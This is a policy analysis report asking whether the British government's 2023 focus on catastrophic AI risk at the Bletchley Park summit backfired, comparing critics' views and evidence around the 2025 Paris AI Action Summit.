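# Did Britain's 2023 focus on catastrophic AI risk backfire?

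## What Britain said about AI risk in 2023, and what would count as backfire

In 2023 the British government made severe risks from the most advanced artificial intelligence the main subject of its AI diplomacy. On 1 and 2 November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of AI. Critics have since argued that Britain's emphasis did damage, and some people who share its worries about AI now agree. They say it provoked a reaction at the Paris summit of 2025 and in Washington, and tied AI safety to the controversies around effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, some of whose funders and members have backed work on AI catastrophe). They also say it allowed voluntary testing to take the place of law and increased competition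 between states.

In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from causes such as AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. "The framing" is the British government's choice in 2023 to present AI policy chiefly as managing severe risks from frontier AI.

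### From the white paper to Bletchley

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the year's first major statement, said little about catastrophic risk. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the white paper to Parliament on 29 March. It set out how existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors, and she wrote in the foreword that the government did not at first intend to legislate. A box on risk assessment briefly mentioned existential risk, alongside biosecurity, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team would monitor. The executive summary focused on more immediate concerns, including privacy, human rights, mental health and discrimination.

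On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), lists among the signatories the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited experts' recent warning about AI's potential to "endanger humanity". The summit's stated scope was still fairly wide, covering the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". Sunak was due to tell London Tech Week on 12 June that Britain could be home to a global regulator,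 Alliance News reported in *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

The government also committed money and staff to AI safety. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it had first given £100 million to a taskforce meant to secure British capability in large AI models and encourage their adoption. It then turned the taskforce towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build ever more general AI, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

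The UK government narrowed the summit's scope on 25 September, when it published an introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The government named two categories of risk: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and each country's domestic policy, adding that this was "not to minimise" them. It also capped attendance at around 100 people. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already criticised the word "frontier" in July, calling "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He had a point, since the official definition depended on what the most advanced models of the day could do.

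Sunak gave the fullest statement of the framing at the Royal Society on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He began with chemical and biological weapons that AI might make easier to build, went on to terrorists and criminals, and ended with the "most unlikely but extreme" case, in which humanity loses control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement, but said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that he didn't want to be "alarmist". He argued that leaders still had to act on an uncertain and unlikely risk because the consequences would be so serious. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme dangers. He declined to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet understood.

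The government released its analysis of the risks in the same week. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes three documents, one of which drew on intelligence assessments. The discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, has the longest treatment of present harms, with whole passages on misinformation, jobs and bias before it covers misuse and loss of control. It describes loss of control as a contested risk, which many experts thought very unlikely and many others thought a real possibility. The paper also states that it is not government policy.

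The press did not always report these qualifications. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) led with extinction in its headline. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened instead with the reassurance, alongside complaints from experts that speculative risks were crowding out attention to real harms. The difference matters for tracing cause and effect, because officials abroad may have reacted to the headlines without ever seeing the caveats. The government is still partly responsible for that, since a prime minister who quotes an extinction warning can foresee the headline.

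The first day at Bletchley consisted of eight roundtables, which the chairs summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. A fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, covered AI's effects on society, and the other four discussed what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The group on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that nobody could yet rule one out for future models. Schaake's group also used the word "existential", but to describe a threat to democracy and human rights.

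On the second day a smaller group met on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies; China is missing. Ministers also told the UK Parliament of a "State of the Science" report to come, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By then, as Chambers reported for the trade magazine *Technology Record*, the next hosts were known: South Korea, then France. The series continued as follows:

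- May 2024, South Korea with the United Kingdom: AI Seoul Summit
- February 2025, France with India, in Paris: AI Action Summit
- February 2026, India, in New Delhi: India AI Impact Summit

### The wording of the Declaration

The catastrophic-risk framing is based on a few phrases in the fourth paragraph of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories said the most significant capabilities of frontier models had potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, mentioned problems of control, and called a better understanding of these risks "especially urgent". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the text.

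The signatories addressed present harms earlier in the document. They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important".

The signatories made different commitments on the two sets of risks. They welcomed efforts already under way elsewhere on bias and privacy, but set themselves a new agenda on frontier AI, which was to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, develop national policies in response, support a research network and meet again. "Catastrophe framing" therefore fairly describes where Britain and its guests put their new effort, but not everything they acknowledged. It would be wrong to say that the Declaration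 left out present harms.

### What backfire means

Backfire here means an outcome that the framing caused and that set back its own aim of reducing severe AI risk. This definition excludes harm to other goals, as well as initiatives that merely achieved little. For example, if the summit drew ministers' attention away from biased hiring software, applicants whom the software rejected would have a real grievance against the government. But the framing would have backfired only if that neglect also made severe risks harder to manage, perhaps by driving away allies the government later needed.

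Critics allege four routes from the framing to such an outcome.

The most direct kind of backfire is *backlash*, in which people act against AI safety because of how Britain presented it. For example, a government might drop the subject from its own summit because its officials found Britain's framing alarmist or bad for growth.

*Association with a disputed movement* could make warnings about catastrophic risk less persuasive. Legislators who come to see the risk as an effective altruist cause may discount the warnings because of who else believes them. Campaigners who want regulation for other reasons may also avoid associating themselves with the warnings.

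*Displacement of law* occurs when ministers point to a testing institute and company promises as proof that they have acted, and the pressure for binding rules eases. This can happen without any opponents.

*Rivalry between states* starts from the fact that a warning about a technology's power also promotes the technology. A government that hears that AI could decide the fate of nations may conclude that it had better develop it first.

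### The test

Each allegation faces the same four conditions:

1. The harm occurred.
2. The actor was responding to the framing.
3. A plausible alternative framing would have made the harm smaller.
4. The loss exceeds the gain.

An allegation that meets the first three conditions has identified a real loss. Whether the framing backfired on balance depends on the fourth, which weighs all the losses against what the framing achieved.

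A speech on the summit's first day shows why the conditions need separate answers. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked at the US embassy in London whether a faulty algorithm that throws a pensioner off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places her remark within a wider complaint about the summit's focus. She was evidently responding to the framing, so the second condition holds. Such criticism is easy to find in the record, but it does not establish a setback, which the first condition requires. The White House disliked the emphasis but still acted on frontier risk. In the same week, President Biden issued an executive order that, as Ritchie and colleagues describe it, required developers of the most advanced systems to report their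 training runs and safety tests to the government.

In March 2023, Donelan declined to legislate on AI before Sunak had taken up the risk of extinction, so the focus on catastrophic risk cannot explain that first decision. It could still explain why the policy lasted.

The third condition calls for a comparison, and the answer can change with the alternative. Three are realistic enough to use.

Without the summit, the G7, the OECD (the club of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI would have carried on their existing work. CSIS counts nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of these bodies, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Those countries would have lost the seat they had at Bletchley. Much else would have stayed the same, including ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the American controls on chip exports to China, which date from October 2022.

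Britain could have held a summit on all AI harms. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. A broader summit might have spared the government some ill will, since most of the civil society groups in London that week were not invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library. But it would also have spread two days of talks over many more subjects and repeated work under way in other forums, which the government gave as its reason for keeping the agenda narrow.

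Britain could have presented the summit as a matter of national security. The intelligence assessments and the passages on weapons and cyberattacks already provided material for this, and in February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Such a summit might have sounded less like science fiction to sceptics, but it might equally have made rivalry worse. CSIS observed that the cybersecurity talks at Bletchley seemed to keep to criminals and other non-state actors, whereas many specialists in Washington saw China as a major part of the problem. At a summit about national security, it would have been harder to avoid discussing China as a threat and harder to arrange for China to attend.

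### An illustrative calculation

Even where the framing contributed to an outcome, its effect may have been small. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

Suppose a hostile turn in some government's AI policy had an 85% chance without the Bletchley summit and a 90% chance with it. The framing then added 5 percentage points, which is one-eighteenth of the 90% chance. If the framing never prevented a hostile turn that would otherwise have come, 17 of every 18 hostile turns that followed Bletchley would have come anyway.

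The same figures look worse when stated as the chance of escaping the hostile turn, which was 15% without the summit and 10% with it. The framing therefore cut that chance by a third. Both descriptions are correct, but a critic will tend to choose this one and a defender the earlier one.

The framing's share of the effect depends almost entirely on the baseline, which is the chance of the same outcome without Bletchley. If that chance were 40% instead of 85%, and the chance with Bletchley stayed at 90%, the framing would account for 50 of the 90 points, or five-ninths. Rival explanations such as elections, commercial competition and new models take up so much of the argument because each one raises the baseline.

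The result also depends on the alternative used for comparison. If a summit on all AI harms would have carried an 88% chance of the same hostile turn, then 3 of the original 5 percentage points came from holding any summit at all, and only 2 can fairly be blamed on the emphasis on catastrophe.

Severity can change the result again, because the framing might have made a likely reaction harsher without making it much more likely. If a hostile turn does 10 units of damage without Bletchley and 12 with it, expected damage rises from 8.5 (85% of 10) to 10.8 (90% of 12). The framing then accounts for about a fifth of the total, compared with one-eighteenth when severity is the same in both cases.

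Nobody can rerun 2023 to measure such numbers, but one can judge from the actors' own words, the sequence of their decisions and the strength of the other causes whether a share is nearer to a twentieth or a half. The fourth condition then compares that share of the damage with the gains. A communiqué would not justify a 5-point rise in the chance of a hostile turn, but a working institute that tests dangerous models before their release might.

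## Three views of what the framing did

Some commentators think Britain worried about the wrong risks and that the later reaction was a deserved correction. Others share Britain's worries but fault the way governments and campaigners acted on them. A third group blames the setbacks on elections, money and competition, and thinks most of what began at Bletchley has survived. Members of each group also disagree, sometimes on the points that matter most to whether the framing backfired.

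### The wrong risks

The bluntest case came two weeks after the Paris summit from Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, argues in four steps:

1. The fear that AI will escape human control and wipe out humanity is speculative. Governments should attend to weapons-making by non-experts, cyberattacks and disinformation.
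2. After the extinction statement of May 2023, politicians were embarrassed to endorse that fear and afraid to dismiss it. They adopted the phrase "AI safety", which was loose enough to cover the real risks and also placate people worried about extinction.
3. The phrase had always suggested extinction, however. The British and American institutes were testing models for the real risks, but their name made them look like "hot-beds of concern about existential risk".
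4. Dropping the phrase clears up the misunderstanding, and the testing can continue.

MacCarthy therefore welcomed the British institute's new name. He also thought Britain and the United States should have signed the Paris statement, because doing so would have confirmed that extinction risk had become a lower priority. He did not want algorithmic bias to lose priority too, and said any testing institute should assess it.

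He objects to less of the framing than his title suggests. He wants governments to test for AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rejects only the concern about loss of control. His third step amounts to a claim that the framing backfired, since it implies that a badly chosen name lowered the standing of useful institutions. He cites no official or survey to show that people saw the institutes this way.

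His chronology is also doubtful. He describes the Seoul summit of May 2024 as devoted almost entirely to safety. But a Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis, published that July, observed that South Korea had dropped "safety" from the summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core themes. The emphasis was therefore already changing nine months before Paris, at a summit that Britain co-hosted.

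Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the change of language for other reasons. *The Paris AI Summit* (2025) starts from the premise that many countries share concerns about AI's effects on work, human rights, inclusion and the environment. It adds that the loudest calls for regulation in the name of safety often come from large companies, which stand to gain if new rules keep competitors out. In the scholars' view, a policy that served workers would need competition law and strong unions, and governments would have to stop treating all AI regulation as a matter of safety. They conclude that the Paris declaration was "a welcome shift" from the talk of existential threats at Bletchley.

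Yet they called the summit as a whole a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI and American pressure was drawing the European Union towards lighter rules. In their view, Britain refused to sign because it was aligned with Washington and already preferred a less precautionary approach than the EU's. Tasioulas and colleagues therefore support the claim that the language needed correcting, but they give much less support to the idea that the wider political reaction was deserved, or that the framing caused it.

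People in this camp also disagree about the value of testing. MacCarthy praised the institutes' joint assessments of new models. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who argued that discussions of AI risk would lack a factual basis until companies adopted proven safety practices.

A milder version of the case accepts that governments will have to deal with existential risk at some point. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent problems because AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity. People closer to the technology dispute this forecast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that biological risks might soon arrive and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". He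 is hardly neutral, since his company builds such systems and he has lobbied for years for policies that match his view. But if he is right, Britain's mistake was raising a real risk a few years early rather than choosing the wrong risk.

### Real risks, poor means

In *Taking control*, written in October 2023 before the summit met, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil called the summit's focus on frontier AI and extinction crucial. But they feared that governments would respond to an extreme danger with weak measures.

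Their first premise is that extinction risk comes mainly from "scaling", or building ever larger and more autonomous models, and that extreme dangers could emerge within two to five years. The second is that governments could, for a short period, act fairly easily because only a few companies could build such models and the necessary hardware was expensive and concentrated in a few places. The third is that voluntary commitments would waste this period.

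Miotti and Wasil directed the third premise at responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and manage the risks it finds. Something similar was on the agenda at Bletchley. They objected that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In nuclear power, the operator must show that a reactor is safe, whereas under a scaling policy development continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Nobody outside the company enforces the promise, and the company may abandon it if it thinks a reckless competitor is getting ahead. There was also no complete list of dangerous abilities to test for, and no reliable safeguard to apply when a test found one.

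They also set out in advance how they would grade the summit:

- **Insufficient:** governments endorse voluntary measures that do not address extinction risk, and scaling continues.
- **Adequate:** governments acknowledge extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling, to require proof of safety and to work towards an international regime.
- **Excellent:** governments agree concrete limits and commit themselves to ending the race to build human-level AI.

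By this standard, Bletchley was insufficient, or nearly so. The signatories did not mention extinction or limit scaling, and the companies agreed to let governments test their models but were not required to. The testing did at least give governments some part in checking the companies' work.

This standard is demanding, and falling short of it does not amount to backfire. Miotti and Wasil wanted a single multinational institution to be the only body allowed to train the most powerful models. Everyone else would have had to use fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training, a cap they put at around the size of ChatGPT. They envisaged a second summit after six months to consider a treaty, with most of the major AI powers signed up within a year. Nothing agreed at Bletchley suggests that governments were ready for this. A legal duty on companies to submit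 their models for testing would be a more plausible alternative, so it is more useful to ask whether the voluntary arrangements made such a duty harder to obtain later.

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, also regards the risks as real, but his diagnosis is nearly the opposite. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that safety advocates may have pushed for binding rules too soon. Public attention arrived before the dangerous capabilities, so advocates had to describe frightening scenarios to justify strict regulation. They usually hedged, but their caveats were lost in short meetings and press coverage, much as Sunak's had been in the newspapers. When evidence suggested that current models added little to biological risk, advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility. Regulating future technology also imposes burdens immediately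 but brings benefits later, so opponents organise easily and stay organised for the next dispute.

Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if AI could become dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents to serve as warnings. This possibility is the main reason his conclusions about the period differ so much from Miotti and Wasil's. Advocates can wait for a better moment if warnings will come, but otherwise 2023 may have been one of the few chances to act.

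Britain does well in Leicht's account. His examples of overreach are mostly Californian and European, especially SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that failed in 2024. He lists Britain as an exception, where a new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments. He considers the AI safety institutes the main success of the period.

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), written after the Paris summit, presents Sunak as the leading example of a method that worked once. Leicht argues that in 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, so the experts who explained it to them could add a warning. By 2025 politicians believed they understood the subject, and they could easily find out which side an expert had taken in earlier disputes. Leicht also blames safety advocates, and the effective altruist circles many of them came from, for choosing to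 concentrate on elites.

This left them without a public following, although polls seemed to show otherwise. Miotti and Wasil had cited a survey, commissioned by the campaign group Control AI, in which 78% of British voters supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. Leicht argued that people approve of safety rules when pollsters ask about them, but don't name them among the issues they care about most. He was also sceptical of rebranding safety as security, because he expected politicians to notice the same people making the same proposals. MacCarthy's remedy, by contrast, depends on the new name changing how people see the work.

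Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is another insider critical of the movement's methods. In a 2024 retrospective, which *GPT2 five years on* quotes at length, he objected to using "safety" as a catch-all term to justify oversight before anyone had properly measured the risks. He warned that people who think they are fighting for the human race may be blind to "the costs of counterreaction". In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) wrote that advocates often fail to realise "how completely crazy they sound". He imagined an earnest young researcher telling a senior policymaker, who is already dealing with a war in Europe and a trade crisis, that something like a god will arrive in two years.

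Clark's company would have to comply with the licensing schemes he criticised, which is a reason for some caution about his view. He was also writing about AI policy in general, and he wrote approvingly of his own participation in the Bletchley and Seoul summits as part of an effort to help governments measure what AI can do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar general complaint, that people focused on existential risk sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition.

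It is therefore hard to find named people in AI safety who say that *Britain's* framing was oversold or badly timed. Leicht and Clark come closest, but Leicht admires the institute and Clark values the summits. Their criticisms are better evidence about the movement's campaigns for regulation than about what the British government did.

### Other causes, lasting gains

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, makes the fullest version of this case in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He argues that Bletchley had sensible and limited aims: to build scientific agreement about frontier risk, give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and prepare for international cooperation. Like the British government, he saw the narrow agenda as complementing the work of other forums.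 Seoul made further progress, but the process then ran into what he calls a "realignment of political priorities", as governments competed to attract investment and adapted to the American election result. He admits that he and many colleagues underestimated the speed and scale of this change.

Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that discussion of present harms in Paris was also "notably muted", which counts against the idea of a deserved correction. If governments had turned away from extinction to concentrate on present harms, those harms should have dominated the discussion. Tasioulas and colleagues did find their concerns in the declaration, so the text and the conversation at the summit may have differed. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the conversation, the hosts had lost interest in most kinds of risk, and distaste for one speculative scenario would not explain that.

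Other writers list similar causes. European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* cites the race between the United States and China and Trump-era politics. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* tentatively suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of competition. Lawfare adds that G7 leaders also narrowed their emphasis on AI risk, and did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats in a later statement. This suggests that the shift went beyond the summits Britain had started, but it is not independent confirmation, because the United States, France and Britain all belong to the G7.

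The framing may still have contributed, since a political realignment can have several causes. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not ask whether memories of Bletchley made it easier for governments to drop the subject, and his proposal implies that presentation matters. He advised against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals and recommended a separate process for safety and security, partly because Washington would find a narrower agenda less threatening. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* takes up a related suggestion, that future summits have one track for frontier AI and another that builds on Paris.

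Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit itself soon after attending its first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023), he reasons from the history of the internet, whose designers gave little thought to how people would abuse it. That omission still leads to cyberattacks and other harms, and he thought a conversation like Bletchley's might prevent the same mistake with AI. Britain had brought in China, without which global rules would mean little. It had also created a policy community with further meetings to prepare for, which he considered useful because officials respond to deadlines. He argued that critics should compare the summit with having nothing, which was the actual alternative, rather than with a better summit.

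That last claim overlooks the work already under way in the G7 and the OECD. And Martin was writing in November 2023, too early to know whether the summit had, as he put it, done no harm. He also warned that "hype hurts security", and thought Sunak's messaging had faltered on this point. He recalled that officials had once warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", in good faith but wrongly, and had diverted effort to a threat that barely existed while flawed software allowed theft and disruption every day. His article therefore supports holding a summit on AI safety more than it supports quoting an extinction warning beforehand.

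In February 2025, Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, observed that the consensus on AI had been different in every year since 2022, and he expected it to be quite different again in 2026. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford (2025) also listed gains that had outlasted the change of mood. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had published safety frameworks in the run-up to Paris, so every leading company investing billions in AI now had one. More countries were setting up bodies like Britain's institute. He acknowledged that the French company Mistral had not produced the framework it promised at Seoul, and that the new French and Indian institutes were mainly joint programmes of existing organisations, without new resources.

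Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025), largely agreed with Wildeford about the causes. He blamed French fundraising, Mistral's closeness to the French government and the attitude of the new American administration. But he thought the hope of coordinating on safety through the summits "seems to be dead", and had little faith in the voluntary commitments that remained. He and Wildeford therefore agreed that Britain was not to blame, but disagreed completely about how much of the summits' safety work survived.

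The mood changed again. In April 2025 Max Tegmark described the atmosphere at a meeting of AI safety experts he had organised in Singapore as "exactly the opposite of Paris", according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). That proves little, since he was describing his own conference, but later signs from Washington are stronger. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 40 sitting members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) cited Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as evidence that talk of human extinction from AI had entered mainstream politics. Amodei also reported that many policymakers were more open to action, but warned that the early measures were at least a year behind the technology.

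So Wildeford was right about the direction. The framing may still have done damage in the meantime, because a delay can do harm even if attention returns. The revival does not show that Britain was right to raise the alarm in 2023, because Leicht would also expect politicians to listen once the risks became more tangible.

### Where the views part

These views differ on six factual questions. None of the writers addressed all six, so some entries in the table below are inferences from their arguments. Where members of a camp disagree, the table gives both positions.

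| Question | Wrong risks | Poor means | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved Paris? | Extinction talk had discredited "safety", and the hosts wanted a more credible agenda. | Advocates had lost credibility, or had secured too little binding agreement to hold the hosts to. | France wanted investment and would have changed the agenda after almost any British summit. |
| What moved Washington? | Officials associated the word "safety" with far-fetched fears, and would accept similar work under another name. | Republicans associated safety with Biden-era regulation, and a new name without new policies would not win them over. | The election and competition with China account for the change, and British language hardly mattered. |
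| Did the link with effective altruism do harm? | Yes. It made practical testing look like part of a campaign about extinction. | Yes. It left safety policy with elite supporters and no public following. | Not much. Opponents used the link to attack policies they already disliked. |
| Was a British law ever likely? | A law on present harms was possible, and the focus on frontier risk drew attention away from it. | Miotti and Wasil: there was a real chance in 2023. Leicht: an early law would have provoked costly opposition. | No. Ministers had reasons to avoid legislation that predated the framing. |
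| Was rivalry between states already fixed? | Not entirely. Less dramatic claims about AI's power would have given states less reason to race. | No. Governments could have limited it by treaty while few companies had the necessary hardware. | Largely. Bletchley at least brought China and the United States into the same discussion. |
| How much are the new institutions worth? | MacCarthy: a good deal, provided they test for real risks, including bias. Dobbe: little until companies adopt proven safety practices. | Miotti and Wasil: little without the power to stop dangerous development. Leicht: more than anything else the movement achieved. | A good deal, because their expertise will still be there when political interest returns. |

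## Did the framing cause the change of course at the Paris summit?

France had settled on a different kind of summit by July 2024, nearly four months before Donald Trump won the American election. His victory therefore cannot explain why the French organisers dropped "safety" from the title, although it may explain some of what happened later. The more likely explanations are France's opinion of Bletchley, its commercial and political aims, and what other countries were asking for.

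### What changed in February 2025

The French government called its meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. It drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, at least ten times Bletchley's limit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend all of them. The agenda left out the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, which had its own roundtable at Bletchley.

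The organisers gave little room to work begun at the earlier summits. Shortly before the Paris meeting, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other contributors had published the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment promised at Bletchley. According to Transformer's harsh account, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the organisers relegated the report to a side event while company executives took centre stage. RUSI noted that the programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Those that had published frameworks used the summit to show new products instead, according to CSIS.

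The signatories were kinder to Bletchley in the final statement, calling it and the Seoul summit "essential" to cooperation on AI safety. They also noted the companies' voluntary commitments and listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among their priorities, so CSIS goes too far in suggesting that safety had disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories no longer described the danger. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, frontier models or loss of control, and the only risks they expressly promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Most of the text concerned access for poorer countries, jobs, energy and market concentration. Transformer reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

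The statement's wording was ready before the summit opened. A Council of the European Union note of 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sent the text to member states' delegations for adoption in Paris. Transformer found the final version identical to a draft it had leaked the week before. The American vice president JD Vance's speech attacking excessive regulation, on 11 February, came too late to change the statement, but American officials may have pressed for changes earlier in private.

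The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories of the Paris statement. CSIS counts 61 signatories. Six of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration are not on the Canadian list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The other 22, including China, signed both, so most of Britain's guests evidently saw no conflict between them.

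A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Reuters also quoted a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer as saying Britain would sign only initiatives that served its national interest. RUSI suggested that Britain may have refused to sign because it wanted to defend the legacy of Bletchley, while Tasioulas and colleagues saw alignment with Washington. The stated reason fits RUSI's reading better, but governments seldom announce that they are following an ally. A specialist at Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, found the refusal unexpected because the Bletchley declaration "went roughly in the same direction". The two declarations are similar on human rights and inclusion, but not on catastrophic harm. In any case, Britain complained that the Paris text did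 too little about security, so its refusal is not evidence that the framing had put governments off the subject.

### Anne Bouverot's explanation

The best evidence for a backlash comes from Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit. On 19 July 2024, the host of an American podcast, the Washington AI Network (2024), asked her whether France had changed the summit's name because AI needed to serve everyone. Bouverot answered that "safety" tends to focus on the risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that the organisers had wanted something else. Her separate reason for choosing "action" was to show, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

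Later in the interview she asked what a summit about frontier models, or about red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), would mean "for citizens around the world". She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change.

The official in charge of the summit said, while explaining its new name, that she disliked what "safety" conveyed. This shows that the renaming was partly a response to how Britain had presented the subject. But she did not mention extinction or Sunak's warnings, and Britain might well have used the word "safety" even for a summit on all AI harms.

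Bouverot also praised the earlier summits for doing "a great job" of bringing countries together and agreeing voluntary commitments, but she thought there were enough such promises. She argued that published results and technical standards should follow, because otherwise people would just have to trust the companies. She said the Paris summit should "take stock" of what companies had already agreed, and that the track on testing would continue. Many safety advocates could have accepted that plan. The organisers nevertheless left the companies' follow-up out of the programme. The framing is unlikely to have caused this omission, because Bouverot already knew all about Bletchley when she described her plans.

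By early 2025 she was more dismissive. Shortly before the summit she told an interviewer that Bletchley had coincided with "a bit of a science fiction moment", when excitement over ChatGPT was at its height, and that there was no current evidence that AI could escape human control. She criticised "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks in Paris, according to *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025). RUSI recorded that banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction".

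In the same interview, however, Bouverot said that France had not caused the change in global discourse. If she was right, her government was following a trend that began elsewhere. But a host accused of demoting safety has an obvious reason to say this, so her denial deserves less weight than her explanation of the name, which she gave under less pressure.

The contrast between science fiction and action was also familiar in French politics by then. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 March 2024, recorded in OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Senator Stéphane Piednoir told Bouverot that the public needed less science fiction and more action. He was talking about fears of mass unemployment and hopes of miraculous growth, and did not mention Britain.

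The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, referred to Bletchley more directly in *AI* (2024), its report to Macron. It observed that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, while France had promoted a vision that recognised risks but also emphasised benefits. The commission thought this line could help to "build a space of international convergence". The French advisers had noticed that Britain's emphasis left room for another country to lead by offering something different. This is closer to competition for influence than to disgust at alarmism, but the British framing still contributed, because the French position would have been less distinctive beside a broader British one.

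When the commission discussed extinction, though, it began with the campaigners' statement of spring 2023, not with anything the British government had said. It described that statement in the text but mistakenly cited an earlier open letter, which had called for a pause in AI development, in the footnote. French officials would have encountered these warnings even if Britain had not held the Bletchley summit.

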